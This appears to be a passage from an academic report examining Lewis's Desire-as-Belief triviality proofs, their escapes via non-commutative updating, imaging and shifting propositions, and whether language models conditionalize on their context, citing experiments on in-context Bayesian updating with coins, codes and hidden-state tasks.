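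They also treat "A is better than B" as a test, which a state passes if A is more desirable than B in it. Suppose three possibilities are equally likely and have values 5, 10 and 15. A is true only in the possibility with value 10, and B is true in the other two, so both have desirability 10 and the state fails the test. The agent then learns that the possibility with value 15 is not actual. A still has desirability 10, but B now has 5, so the new state passes. Ordinary factual news has therefore led her to stop ruling out "A is better than B". Conditionalization never allows this, since it cannot raise a credence of zero.

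A similar test for good-A would check whether A is better news than a tautology. An agent for whom A is good news passes and can then learn A. If she learns A first, however, A is no longer news to her and the test fails. The first half of line 7, that A followed by good-A leads to absurdity, therefore holds in the model. This now seems tolerable, because good-A now means something like "A would be welcome news". The proof fails in the model only at the last step, which uses commutativity to infer that the opposite order also leads to absurdity.

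An order effect would therefore rescue Good News only if the agent could take in good-A followed by A but not A followed by good-A. Small differences in credence that depend on the order of the evidence are not enough. Up to line 6, the proof uses only one consequence of the two properties, that an agent who has learned A and then good-A gains nothing from learning A again. An agent could satisfy this even if it violated commutativity for weather reports and film reviews.

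The escape also creates a problem for anyone who wants to read a probability of 0.9 as a credence in good-A. A state either passes a test or fails it, so nothing in the model corresponds to being 90% confident that telling the sister would be good. Russell and Hawthorne also say that they do not claim their models are realistic.

One could keep commutativity by letting "good" mean good according to the agent's present state of mind. Hájek and Pettit make a proposal of this kind, on which good-A may be a different proposition for different states of mind. The proof's conclusion is then harmless. It is only that A cannot be better news than a tautology according to a state that already includes A, which is already clear to anyone who understands desirability.

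Russell and Hawthorne reply that such theses fail for agents who are unsure of their own state. Suppose you are looking at a painting that is either a real Rembrandt, worth 15, or an excellent forgery, worth 5. You can tell if it is real, but if it is a forgery, you can't rule out that it is real, so you value it at the average, 10. Now suppose it is a forgery, and you learn that you currently value it at 10. This tells you which state you are in, and therefore that the painting is a forgery. Your valuation drops to 5, although you have just learned that it was 10. They add that the revised principles are also less appealing, since it is unclear why learning one's old valuation should fix the new one.

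### Certainty without ratios

In Lewis's 1996 proof, the agent conditionalizes on "A or good-A", and lines 7 and 8 compare her credences before and after. That comparison depends on conditionalization preserving the ratios between her credences in the cases she hasn't ruled out. A shorter argument omits the comparison. Let Q again be the agent's credences after she learns "A or good-A", using any update rule, and suppose only that the update makes her certain of what she learned.

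If Desire-as-Belief and Invariance hold when she goes on to learn A, and she conditionalizes on A, then A and good-A must be independent in Q. Their negations are then independent as well, and her credence that both are false is the product of her credences that each is false. But she is certain that at least one of them is true, so

(1 − Q(A)) × (1 − Q(good-A)) = 0.

She must therefore be certain of A or certain of good-A. Someone who heard the friend's remark would have to become certain that the sister will hear, or certain that it would be good if she did, though the remark favours neither conclusion. Unlike Lewis's argument, this one does not end in contradiction, because an agent could update in this bizarre way. But it shows that an agent can't satisfy the theses merely by using another rule to spread her credence over the three remaining cases.

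The same equation applies if she keeps some doubt about the evidence, as a cautious person would. If her credence that both propositions are false falls only to 0.01, the product is 0.01. At least one of the two factors is then 0.1 or less, so her credence in at least one of the two propositions, A and good-A, taken individually, must be 0.9 or more. If both began at 1/2, that is still a very large increase to make because of such a remark. Conditionalization would raise each of them to 2/3. For both to stop there and remain independent, she would have to keep a credence of 1/9 that the friend's remark was false.

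The argument now depends mainly on the update on A. It still assumes that when the agent learns A, her credence in good-A moves to her earlier credence in good-A given A, but it does not depend on how the update changes her other opinions.

### Nearly conditionalizing

We can't expect any real system to conditionalize exactly, so we need to know how large an error would let an agent avoid the triviality result. The following calculation is original to this report and uses the example with four equally likely cases, in which the agent learns "A or good-A" and then A.

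The total variation distance between two credence functions is the largest difference between the credences they give to any one proposition. Suppose that each of the two updates ends within distance d of where conditionalization would have taken the agent from the state she was in. Suppose also that Desire-as-Belief holds to within e in each state after an update, and that learning A changes the desirability of A by at most h. Then:

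1. Conditionalizing on "A or good-A" would put her credence in good-A at 2/3, so Q(good-A) is at least 2/3 − d.
2. It would also put her credence in good-A given A at 1/2. The error that raises this most takes d from the case where A is true and not good and adds it to the case where A is true and good. The result is (1/3 + d) / (2/3), which equals 1/2 + 1.5d.
3. She then learns A with a further error of at most d, so her credence in good-A ends up no higher than 1/2 + 2.5d.
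4. Her credence in good-A has therefore fallen by at least 1/6 − 3.5d.
5. Meanwhile, the desirability of A has fallen by at most h. Before and after, it was within e of her credence in good-A, so that credence can have fallen by at most 2e + h.

Lines 4 and 5 together give

1/6 ≤ 3.5d + 2e + h.

(Line 2 assumes that d is below 1/3. If it is larger, the inequality holds anyway.)

If Desire-as-Belief and Invariance hold exactly, e and h are zero and d must be at least 1/21, or about 0.048. So an agent whose credences after both updates are within 0.04 of what conditionalization prescribes cannot satisfy both principles in this example. If we let desirability and credence differ by up to 0.05, the minimum d drops to about 0.019. If we let them differ by up to 1/12, or about 0.083, an agent who conditionalizes perfectly can satisfy this looser version of Desire-as-Belief in the example.

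The threshold of 1/21 is cautious because it adds up worst cases that cannot all occur together. Errors of 1/12 are enough for her to satisfy both Desire-as-Belief and Invariance. Suppose that learning "A or good-A" leaves her with credences of 1/3, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/12 in the four cases, in the order of the earlier table, and that learning A then leaves her with 7/12 and 5/12 in the first two. Each update is off by exactly 1/12, and her credence in good-A is 7/12 both times. If the desirability of A is also 7/12 both times, she satisfies both theses. The true threshold for this example is between 1/21 and 1/12.

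For this agent, the friend's remark must also have raised the desirability of A from 1/2 to 7/12. Russell and Hawthorne's argument against Desire-as-Belief rules this out, since on their assumptions learning "A or good-A" does not change the desirability of A. If we add that requirement, her credence in good-A must stay at 1/2, while conditionalization would raise it to 2/3. A single update must then differ from conditionalization by at least 1/6.

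The gap between desire and belief can also be larger than in the four-case example, and with some starting credences it is as large as Hájek and Pettit warned. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.01 in A and 0.1 in good-A, and that the two are independent. Conditionalizing on "A or good-A" raises her credence in good-A to about 0.92, but her credence in good-A given A stays at 0.1. When she then learns A, her credence in good-A falls back to 0.1. If Invariance holds, her desire and her belief must differ by at least 0.4 either before or after she learns A.

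In this example, her credence in A is only 0.09 by the time she learns it, so a small error in the first update can greatly change her credence in good-A given A. Russell and Hawthorne's version avoids this weakness because it needs only the first update. To keep her credence in good-A at 0.1, that update would have to differ from conditionalization by about 0.82. An agent could hardly be further off than that, so slight inaccuracy in updating isn't a general defense of Desire-as-Belief.

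All of these figures concern updates on A and on "A or good-A", so an agent's average accuracy on other kinds of evidence doesn't affect them. An agent who updates almost perfectly on weather reports could still misjudge "A or good-A" badly enough to escape the proofs, and an agent who usually updates poorly might happen to get both of these updates right.

### Other ways of changing one's mind

Jeffrey's rule departs from conditionalization by design. It can make the order of experiences matter, at least if we take each experience to fix a new credence in the evidence. If one glimpse through the curtain sets a person's credence in cloud at 0.8 and another sets it at 0.6, the final credence depends on which glimpse came last. Russell and Hawthorne point out that this does not conflict with commutativity in their sense, which covers only updates on propositions. Lewis's 1988 proof against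 Desire-as-Belief uses Jeffrey's rule, so a refutation can succeed even against an agent for whom the order of experiences matters.

Other rules let new information displace old. In the theory of belief revision that the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors helped develop, an agent who has accepted that snow is not white can still learn that it is white and give up her earlier opinion. If she hears the two claims in the opposite order, she ends up with the opposite view, so the rule is not commutative. Gärdenfors proved a triviality result for conditionals, and Russell and Hawthorne show that its assumptions are inconsistent with commutativity. For desire, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* reports that John Collins showed in 1988 that a non-numerical version of Desire-as-Belief conflicts with plausible constraints on belief revision. Triviality results can therefore still apply to an agent whose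 updating is not commutative.

In 1997, Byrne and Hájek examined how Lewis's case fares under rival versions of decision theory, including other accounts of how a rational agent may change her mind, and proved a stronger version of his 1996 result. On their account, the anti-Humean can still appeal to causal decision theory or to hyper-idealized agents, or deny that decision theory can express anti-Humeanism at all.

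The causal escape can be seen as a change of update rule. According to *Supposition and Choice*, the expected value of A always involves, at least implicitly, revising beliefs to accommodate A. Revising by conditionalizing gives Jeffrey's evidential theory, while revising by imaging gives the causal theory. An agent who images on A moves her credence in each possibility where A is false to the possibility that would have been the case if A had been true.

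Williams compares imaging with other formulations of causal decision theory. In one of these, the agent divides her credence among hypotheses about what depends causally on what, and conditionalizes on A within each hypothesis. If she is certain which hypothesis is true, this is the same as ordinary conditionalizing, and Lewis's proof applies again. With imaging, however, Williams finds that Desire-as-Belief is consistent, provided that good-A means "if A were true, things would be good". Imaging on A already supposes that A is true, so supposing it again to evaluate good-A adds nothing. The credence in good-A is therefore the same before and after imaging on A, and independence, in the form the causal proof needs, holds automatically.

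In the four-case example, three cases have credence 1/3 each after the agent learns "A or good-A". If she conditionalizes on A, the case where A is false and good-A is true drops out, and her credence in good-A falls to 1/2. If she images on A, that case's 1/3 moves to the case where both are true, and her credence in good-A stays at 2/3. If the good outcome has value 1 and the other has value 0, the causal desirability of A is also 2/3, as Desire-as-Belief requires.

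Williams nevertheless rejects imaging as a guide to action. Suppose the devil offers you a game with a very long series of coin tosses. If every toss lands heads, you go to hell. Otherwise you get two sweets. If you refuse to play, you get one. All heads is extremely unlikely but possible, and hell is bad enough that you should refuse. But on some respectable theories of conditionals, it is true that if you tossed the coin that many times, it would not land heads every time. If you follow imaging, you then give hell no weight and should play for the extra sweet.

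This objection is strong if those theories of conditionals are right, but a defender of imaging may prefer a different one. Williams admits this dependence but expects similar trouble wherever imaging departs from the objective chances. Where imaging agrees with the chances, the chance version of Lewis's proof applies. This makes the causal escape hard to sustain, though someone could still take it by defending imaging in cases where it departs from the chances.

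### A refutation without any update

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance, and with it Lewis's argument, but in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* they offer their own counterexample to Desire-as-Belief, which does not use updating. In their example, you are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, when both fall overboard. They are in equal danger, and you care about them equally. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann were saved, and just as certain about Bob. You find it about twice as desirable that both are saved as that only one is. By Desire-as-Belief, your credence that it would be good to save both must then be about twice your credence that it would be good to save Ann. Since no credence can exceed 1, your credence that it would be good to save Ann can be no higher than about 1/2, which contradicts your being almost certain of it.

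Your confidence that saving Ann would be good would have to be at most 1/2. With six friends in the water, your confidence that saving any one of them would be good could be at most 1/6. The example works equally well if desirability is causal, since the consequence of saving two people is about twice as good as that of saving one.

Suppose your credence is 0.9 that saving Ann would be good and 0.95 that saving both Ann and Bob would be. By Desire-as-Belief, saving both is then only about 5% more desirable than saving Ann. Yet someone who had already pulled Ann out would go to great trouble to save Bob. A defender of Desire-as-Belief might say that the value of each rescue depends on the other. Perhaps Ann and Bob hate each other, and each would be happier if the other drowned. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that such effects would have to be enormous, and that rationality would have to demand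 them.

Decision theory alone leaves the zero point of desirability open, so a more technical reply is that "twice as desirable" has no meaning. But Desire-as-Belief fixes the scale, with 0 for what is certainly bad and 1 for what is certainly good. If it is certainly bad that both drown, then saving both is twice as desirable as saving Ann if and only if you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of saving both and a 50% chance of saving neither.

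Because nothing in the example changes over time, it makes no difference whether the agent conditionalizes, images or ignores new evidence. The example establishes less than Lewis's proof in another way, because it shows only that reason does not require Desire-as-Belief, not that every agent violates it. The attitudes to Ann and Bob are reasonable and violate the thesis, but an agent who thought that saving both was hardly better than saving one could satisfy it at that moment. One would have to look at her actual attitudes to find out. For a tuned model, this means comparing how strongly it favours saving one person and saving both. If it answers "Yes" with a probability near 1 in each case, the numbers may be reasonable as credences that the rescues would be good, but they are poor measures of how desirable the rescues are.

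The example assumes only two levels of goodness. Suppose instead that A can be good to any degree from 0 to 1, and that the desirability of A must equal its expected degree of goodness, which is the sum of each degree multiplied by your credence that A is good to that degree. You can then be sure that saving Ann would be good and just as sure that saving both would be better. A desirability of 0.9 could come from certainty that telling the sister would be good to degree 0.9, or from a credence of 0.9 that it would be perfect and 0.1 that it would be worthless, so it is no longer a credence of 0.9 that something is good.

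Lewis extended his result to theses of this kind, but he again assumed Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that without that assumption the thesis with many levels is consistent, provided that propositions about degrees of goodness do not have fixed contents. Suppose that a voter thinks a party's victory would be very bad, then hears its leader and changes her mind. She now ranks the same possibilities in which the party wins at a higher level, so "things are good to degree 0.7" is true in different possibilities than before. If she updates by conditionalizing, her credence in each proposition given A stays fixed when she learns A, but her credence given A in the sentence "things are good to degree 0.7" can change, because the sentence no longer expresses the same proposition. Like Hájek and Pettit, they give up the assumption that good-A is the same proposition in every state of mind.

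## What it is for a language model to update on a context

The triviality proofs are about credences in propositions, but a language model assigns probabilities to tokens, so we have to decide which of its probabilities to treat as P, and what the model learns when it reads a sentence, before we can ask whether it conditionalizes. The phrase "conditioning on its context" has at least three senses, and in one of them every language model conditionalizes perfectly.

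### Conditionalizing on how a text begins

*On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) treats a language model as a probability distribution over finite strings. The probability of a continuation given a context is then the probability that a string begins with the context followed by the continuation, divided by the probability that it begins with the context. This is the ratio formula for conditionalization, where the evidence is that the string begins with the context. If a model gives the opening "My sister" a probability of 0.0002 and the opening "My sister called" a probability of 0.00001, it gives "called" a probability of 0.05 after "My sister".

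Any autoregressive model, meaning one that produces text one token at a time, conditionalizes in this sense. This follows from the chain rule, which gives a string's probability as the product of its next-token probabilities. Dividing the product for an opening by the product for the same opening without its last token returns the model's probability for that token. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) sets out how to convert a distribution over strings into next-token probabilities and back. Training quality makes no difference, so a network with random weights conditionalizes as exactly as a well-trained one.

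*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives examples of models whose next-token probabilities are valid but which give some probability to texts that never end. In one example, a model that has written the letter "b" can neither stop nor go back to "a", so every finite string containing "b" has probability zero, and the probabilities of all finite strings add up to less than 1. But if we count endless texts as well, "the text begins with b" still has a definite probability, and conditionalizing on it works as before.

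Lewis's proof does not apply to these probabilities, however, because two openings cannot overlap as A and good-A do in the four-case example. Either they exclude each other or one extends the other. Some events about strings do overlap, such as the word "hospital" occurring somewhere and the word "good" occurring somewhere, but adding text to a context never conditionalizes on those events alone. The event that a text begins with either A or good-A has a probability, which is the sum of theirs, but it is not an opening, because a user has to type one particular text. If they type "Either she will hear or it would be good if she did", that is a third opening. It is probably much rarer than "She will hear", even though the proposition it expresses is at least as probable as the proposition that she will hear.

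When developers tune a model, they often train it only on the responses and not on the prompts. The network still produces probabilities for the words of a user's message, but nothing at this stage adjusts them to how often users write such things, so we can't treat the probability of a prompt as the model's prior credence in anything. This doesn't affect the probability of a response given the prompt, because the prompt's probability cancels when we divide the joint probability of prompt and response by it.

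### Credences from answers

To apply the proof, we need to attach numbers to propositions. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's credence in p using its answers to "Is it the case that p?" The credence is the total probability of all the ways of assenting ("yes", "sure", "I couldn't agree more") divided by the total probability of assenting and dissenting together. Suppose the question is whether telling the sister would be good, and a model gives 0.45 to "Yes", 0.09 to other forms of assent and 0.06 to all forms of dissent. The remaining 0.40 goes to replies such as "I can't advise on family matters". The model's credence is then 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9, although the probability of "Yes" itself is only 0.45.

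The definition covers every proposition one can ask about, including "A or good-A". It doesn't require credences to be coherent, so a model's credences in p and not-p may not add up to 1. According to Hofweber and colleagues, a model trained to be truthful ought to have coherent credences, but it may fail to. They also restrict the definition to what a model reveals in its answers, which makes it useless for a model that has learned to lie.

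Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, prefer to look inside the network for a representation of truth that is accurate on settled matters, coherent across logical combinations and rephrasings, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the output. These standards are hard to apply to good-A because accuracy must be tested on sentences whose truth is not in dispute, and Herrmann and Levinstein themselves set aside much of philosophy for that reason. One would have to find the representation with questions about cities and numbers and then assume that it also covers what is good, an assumption that could easily be wrong. In earlier work they examined probes, small separate models trained to detect truth from a network's internal numbers, and found that accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the sentences included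 negations.

Suppose we settle for taking the model's credences from its answers. Let E be the proposition that the sister is visiting on Sunday, and A the proposition that she will hear about the lost job. In separate conversations, the model gives E a credence of 0.5 and "A and E" a credence of 0.3. Conditionalization requires the model's credence in A to be 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 after it learns E. But when the user writes that the sister is visiting on Sunday and then asks about A, the model answers 0.8.

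This doesn't violate any law of string probability. For simplicity, suppose the model answers only "Yes" or "No" and the three texts are equally probable.

| Text | Probability of the text | Probability of the text followed by "Yes" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it the case that E?" | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| "Is it the case that A and E?" | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.3 |
| "E. Is it the case that A?" | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.8 |

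Within each row the model conditionalizes perfectly, but the chain rule doesn't relate the rows to each other, because none of these texts is the beginning of another. It would allow any number between 0 and 1 in the last column, and would even allow the model to give "A and E" a higher probability than E. It also doesn't relate the two numbers compared in Desire-as-Belief. "Should I tell her?" and "Would it be good if I told her?" begin different texts, so any agreement between the answers comes from what the model has learned.

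It is also unclear whether the update is the step that went wrong. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for getting models to ask informative questions, distinguishes p(a|b), a conditional probability derived from a joint distribution over a and b, from p(a;b), a probability of a that merely depends on b in some way. A model's probability for a after reading b is p(a;b). The paper points out that multiplying the probability of a hypothesis by the probability of an answer with that hypothesis in the context generally gives a different joint distribution from multiplying the probability of the answer by the probability of the hypothesis with that answer in the context.

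In our example, the model gives "A and E" a probability of 0.3 when asked directly. Multiplying its credence in E by its credence in A after reading E gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the model also gives A 0.45 on its own, and gives E 0.8 after reading A, the product is 0.36. We then have three values for P(A and E), and what conditionalizing on E requires depends on which one we use. If we use 0.4, the model has conditionalized perfectly, but only because we used its answer after reading E to define the joint probability. Choudhury and colleagues choose one way of building the joint distribution and have a program discard hypotheses that conflict with earlier answers, because the model's own updates often failed to do so. A system like this may come much closer to conditionalizing than the model does alone.

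Comparing texts that contain the same sentences in different orders can provide a real test of whether string probabilities obey Bayes' theorem. Imran and colleagues used sentences such as "My favourite author is Jane Austen" and "I prefer reading social observers". In separate copies of the model, they measured the probability of the author's name on its own, of the remark after the name, and of the name after the remark. The chain rule doesn't constrain the third probability, but Bayes' theorem relates it to the other two. They used the total probability of the words as a proxy for credence, and they say it is unclear whether this captures the beliefs that would guide action.

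### Inferring what kind of text it is

The best-known argument that models are Bayesian concerns a third kind of probability. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, begin with a prompt that says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The model GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish". Their explanation is that each document in the training data has a hidden "concept", such as being a short biography, which shapes the whole text. To predict such documents well, a model has to work out the concept from the text so far, and it does the same with a prompt. Its prediction is an average over concepts:

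P(output given prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output given concept and prompt) × P(concept given prompt).

Suppose that one document in ten states people's nationalities in this way, and that each example in the prompt is five times as probable in such a document as in any other. The odds that this is the right concept start at 1 to 9 and rise by a factor of five with each example, so the probability is 0.36 after one example, 0.74 after two, and 0.93 after three.

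Xie and colleagues assume that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the right concept is among those in the data. Prompts are also unusual compared with the training data, where "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely follows "German", so the examples must reveal more about the concept than this difference obscures. Under these conditions, they prove that the model's most probable answer is the best one, given enough examples. The theorem only establishes which answer is most probable, not that the probabilities of the answers change in the ratios that Lewis's proof needs. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also treats concepts as learned in training and evoked by prompts.

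Even a perfect posterior over concepts is the wrong kind of credence for the proof, because it is about what sort of text this is, while good-A is about the sister. When a user adds that the sister is in hospital, "Yes" may become less probable because a hospital is a bad place to hear such news, or because the text now looks like one in which a careful adviser is speaking. Both inferences are reasonable, but only the first is an update on a fact about the sister.

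### Fixed weights as a single prior

As Herrmann and Levinstein note, each new conversation with a model starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. Some epistemologists hold that a rational person has one fixed prior, and that her credences at any time come from conditionalizing it on all her evidence up to then. Similarly, the model's weights might be such a prior, and the context might be its total evidence.

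The comparison is exact for string probabilities. For elicited credences, fixed weights guarantee only that the same text always leads to the same probabilities. A program that returned 0.8 whenever the word "sister" appeared, and 0.3 otherwise, would also meet that condition, but it would not be conditionalizing on anything. The model has a single prior only if its credences after different contexts are all conditional probabilities of one distribution, and whether they are is the point at issue.

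*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's static weights from its predictions, which change as its own earlier answers accumulate in the context. Statisticians have shown that if a sequence of predictions is exchangeable, meaning that the order of the observations doesn't affect their joint probability, the predictor behaves as though it had a prior over a hidden quantity and updated it by Bayes' rule. A weaker condition, the martingale property, requires the current prediction to equal the expected value of later predictions under the model's own probabilities, which is enough for a generalized kind of posterior. Fixed weights don't guarantee either condition, so researchers have to test for them.

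### Learning a fact and reading a sentence

Strictly, a model that reads the sentence E learns that this sentence appears in this place, though so far we have assumed that it learns the proposition E. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) compares a model's view of the world to a set of cameras. We can condition the model on a camera showing a diamond in the vault, but not on the diamond being there.

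In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) use separate symbols to distinguish the probability that someone writes a text from the probability that the text is true, and they model a text as the product of a writer's beliefs. Reading "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago" raises the probability that the speaker is a Viking hero and lowers the probability that the speaker is reviewing a coffee maker. We can learn about the swords from the text only through what such a speaker would believe and choose to say.

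The two probabilities are related, since string probabilities can contain information about meaning, given assumptions about the people who wrote the strings. Merrill and colleagues prove that if writers pick at random among the sentences they believe, then one sentence entails another exactly when a writer who has just produced the first is as likely to produce the second as to repeat the first. They prove a similar result for writers who try to be informative and brief. But these results recover entailment, not a credence, and for ten-word sentences they estimate that counting frequencies would take about ten million times GPT-3's training data. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* adds that how often people report something can differ from how often it happens. It cites a study in which text-only models' beliefs about the colours of objects followed the frequencies in text more closely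 than they followed human judgments.

The distinction can explain the whole discrepancy in our example. Suppose that users who are going to tell their sister mention a visit 40% of the time when there is one, that other users mention it 15% of the time, and that nobody invents a visit. The probability that a user is going to tell their sister and mentions a visit is then 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the probability that a user is not going to tell her and mentions a visit is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. An ideal Bayesian who reads the message should therefore give A a credence of 0.12 / 0.15 = 0.8, whereas one who learns only that the sister is visiting should give it 0.6.

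Statisticians know this problem from simpler cases. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which someone rolls a die and tells you either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, choosing at random when both are true. If you hear the first report, you might conditionalize on that set and give 3 a probability of 1/4. But a 3 leads to the other report half the time, so the right answer is 1/6. The mistake is to conditionalize only on the content of the report when you have also learned that someone chose to make it. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) discusses when conditionalizing on the content alone gives the right answer. The condition, known as coarsening at random, is that the report must be equally likely in every case in which it is true. No way of choosing between the two reports about the die meets this condition. A 1 always leads to the first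 report, so a 3 would always have to lead to it too, but a 6 always leads to the second, so a 3 would also always have to lead to the second, which is impossible.

The remark "A or good-A" would rarely meet it either, since people who know that both are true usually say so. Take the four equally likely cases again, and suppose that a friend makes the remark with probability 0.1 if both propositions are true, 0.4 if exactly one is, and never if neither is. A reader's credence in good-A then becomes 5/9, and her credence in good-A given A becomes 1/5. These are further apart than the 2/3 and 1/2 that follow from learning the disjunction alone. Suppose instead that the probabilities are 0.4 if both are true, 0.2 if exactly one is, and 0.1 if neither is, because the friend is sometimes mistaken. Both credences are then 2/3, so A and good-A remain independent and Desire-as-Belief can still hold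 after the remark. The reader conditionalizes perfectly on what she has read in both examples, so whether she reaches Lewis's contradiction at this point depends on how likely she thinks the friend is to make the remark in each of the four cases.

### Can a context deliver exactly one proposition?

The proof also relies on closure, meaning that conditionalizing a reasonable state always yields another reasonable state. For strings, the corresponding premise holds trivially because the network's last step gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so the result is well defined whatever text a user adds. For propositions, we need to know whether some text has exactly the effect of learning A.

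Hofweber and colleagues doubt that the question makes sense yet. Humans get evidence from perception and from what others tell them, but Hofweber and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. They conclude that the Bayesian norm for updating does not apply to present models. They discuss changing a model's beliefs by fine-tuning or by editing the network directly, and they regard both as things done to the model rather than as its response to reasons. That seems right about editing, but a user's message is much more like testimony. A model that answers differently because the message contains the information that the sister is in hospital is at least doing what a person does with testimony. In any case, the proof depends on the credences changing in a certain way, whether or not a norm requires them to.

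Writing "Suppose that E" might bring the update closer to a bare proposition, and it fits Russell and Hawthorne's preference for treating updates as suppositions. Experiments in *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this works only in part. The models received information about a biased coin and then saw sixteen new tosses. An agent who has accepted that the probability of heads is exactly 0.55 should not change her estimate after a few more tosses. When instructed to assume such a probability, none of the models revised how many heads they expected in the next hundred tosses, but four of the six studied most closely did revise the probability they gave for heads on the next toss. In those four models, the instruction fixed the proposition for only one of the two questions, whereas an agent who has learned a proposition relies on it for every question.

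Two texts with the same content can also leave a model in different states. For anyone who thinks a coin's tosses are independent, a list of 64 tosses and a summary of how many were heads are the same evidence about the coin. Li and colleagues chose cases where the list and the summary led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four of the six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. In another, it moved 2.5 times as far after the list as after the summary. They suggest that the models work out the weight of their evidence afresh from the text, rather than keeping a running count. When three of the models could first reason in writing, they wrote out the counts and gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms close to the right weight.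 Closure is therefore more plausible for a model that reasons before it answers, at least where the evidence is as simple as a count.

A model might update on a context without learning any proposition for certain. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* recalls Jeffrey's example of a person who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. She changes her credences that it is green, blue or violet, but she need not become certain of any proposition about how it looked. In the example of the visit, the ideal reader's update doesn't follow Jeffrey's rule for E either, because the rule keeps credences given E fixed while the credence in E changes, and her credence in A given E goes from 0.6 to 0.8. The rule would apply only if we took the evidence to be the message itself.

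The proof doesn't need full closure. Lines 1 to 6 show that A and good-A must be independent in any state from which the agent could learn A. To get a contradiction, we need only one context that makes them correlated, which is easy to write. "I'll only tell her if it would be good for her" should work, whatever else the model infers from it. The next message is harder to write, because it has to work like learning A. After reading it, the model should be nearly certain that the sister will hear, its credence in good-A should equal its earlier credence in good-A given A, and it should have no new reason to welcome or regret her hearing. "She's going to find out anyway" would fail because it sounds resigned, which suggests that her hearing would be bad. A more neutral message might succeed. Researchers could check the effect on credences by asking the model about all four combinations of A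 and good-A before and after the message.

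## Tests of in-context updates against Bayes' rule

To test whether a language model conditionalizes, one has to know what its probability ought to be after it reads the evidence. Some researchers set an artificial problem, such as estimating the bias of a coin, and calculate the correct posterior, which is the probability that Bayes' rule gives after the evidence. Others ask for the model's own probabilities before the evidence, along with its own estimates of how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and combine these by Bayes' rule. (Tests of order and drift, such as those by Kim and colleagues, need no reference posterior.)

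Lewis's proof concerns only the agent's own probabilities. A model with absurd opinions about what is good could still conditionalize perfectly. A model could also often reach the right answer without conditionalizing, and one that misses the correct posterior in an artificial problem may have started from a different prior.

### Small networks trained on one kind of problem

The closest agreement with Bayes' rule comes from networks far too small to hold a conversation. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with about 2.7 million weights each. In one task, a random code pairs each of twenty inputs with a different output, and the network sees the pairs one at a time. After sixteen pairs, four outputs remain, so the correct prediction gives each a probability of 1/4. There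 are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, far too many to memorize. On new codes, the total variation distance between the network's predictions and the exact posterior averaged 0.027. In another task, the network tracked a system that moves at random between five hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, and the average distance was 0.018.

In the four-case example, an agent must depart from conditionalization by at least 0.048 to satisfy Desire-as-Belief and Invariance exactly. These small networks depart from Bayes' rule by less than that on average, though on evidence that has nothing to do with goodness. Agarwal and colleagues explain why one might expect the networks to be this close. If training problems come from a fixed distribution, the predictor with the lowest expected error uses that distribution as its prior and conditionalizes. They ran the experiments because the mathematics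 doesn't guarantee that a given network will learn to be that predictor.

The claim is limited to problems in which evidence can be absorbed one item at a time. Some networks updated well on one kind of evidence and not another. An LSTM, an older type of network, was off by only 0.009 bits on the codes but by about 0.41 bits on the hidden states. One bit is the difference in uncertainty between two equally likely options and four. Good updating on codes is therefore weak evidence of good updating on anything else, at least for that network.

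*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests ordinary language models such as Qwen 3.5-9B on the hidden-state task, where they have to work out the system from the context alone. It compares their predictions with the exact predictions and reports that the models come to represent the probabilities of the hidden states internally.

### Coins and cards

Ordinary language models learn from text, so nobody chooses their prior for a new problem. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured this prior for coin flips in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They gave several small open models fifty versions of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", and found that every model favoured heads.

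They then told the models about biased coins. When they stated the bias in a sentence, the models without instruction tuning mostly ignored it and gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated chance of heads was 0% or 100%. Listing actual flips worked much better. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, though some error remained even after a hundred. The poor response to stated biases is a problem for applying Lewis's proof, because A and "A or good-A" would also reach a model as sentences. The newer models that Li and colleagues tested did use a stated probability, but some used it for only one of two questions.

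In a further test, the coin's probability of heads changed from 75% for the first fifty flips to 25% for the next fifty. A standard Bayesian estimate of a fixed bias counts all flips equally. The estimate fitted the models' predictions better when each new flip multiplied the weight of all earlier flips by a constant factor, which ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across models. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama without instruction tuning, the factor was 0.88, so a flip ten places before the latest one counted 28% as much.

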